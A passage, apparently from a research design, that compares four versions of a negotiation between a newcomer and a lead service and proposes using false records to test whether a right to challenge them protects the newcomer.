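2. They exchange offers only, but with as many turns as arguing agents use.
3. A neutral program also shows the newcomer the records.
4. The lead service presents the records itself, and the newcomer can challenge them.

The difference between versions 1 and 2 is the effect of extra turns, and the difference between 2 and 3 is the effect of information. The difference between 3 and 4 is the effect of receiving that information from an interested party and being able to argue about it. This effect could be negative, since the newcomer has more reason to distrust the lead service than to distrust a neutral program. Repeating versions 3 and 4 with false records would show whether the right to challenge protects the newcomer from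 a bad contract. If newcomers did as well in version 3 as in version 4, whether the records were true or false, a community could publish its records and skip the argument.
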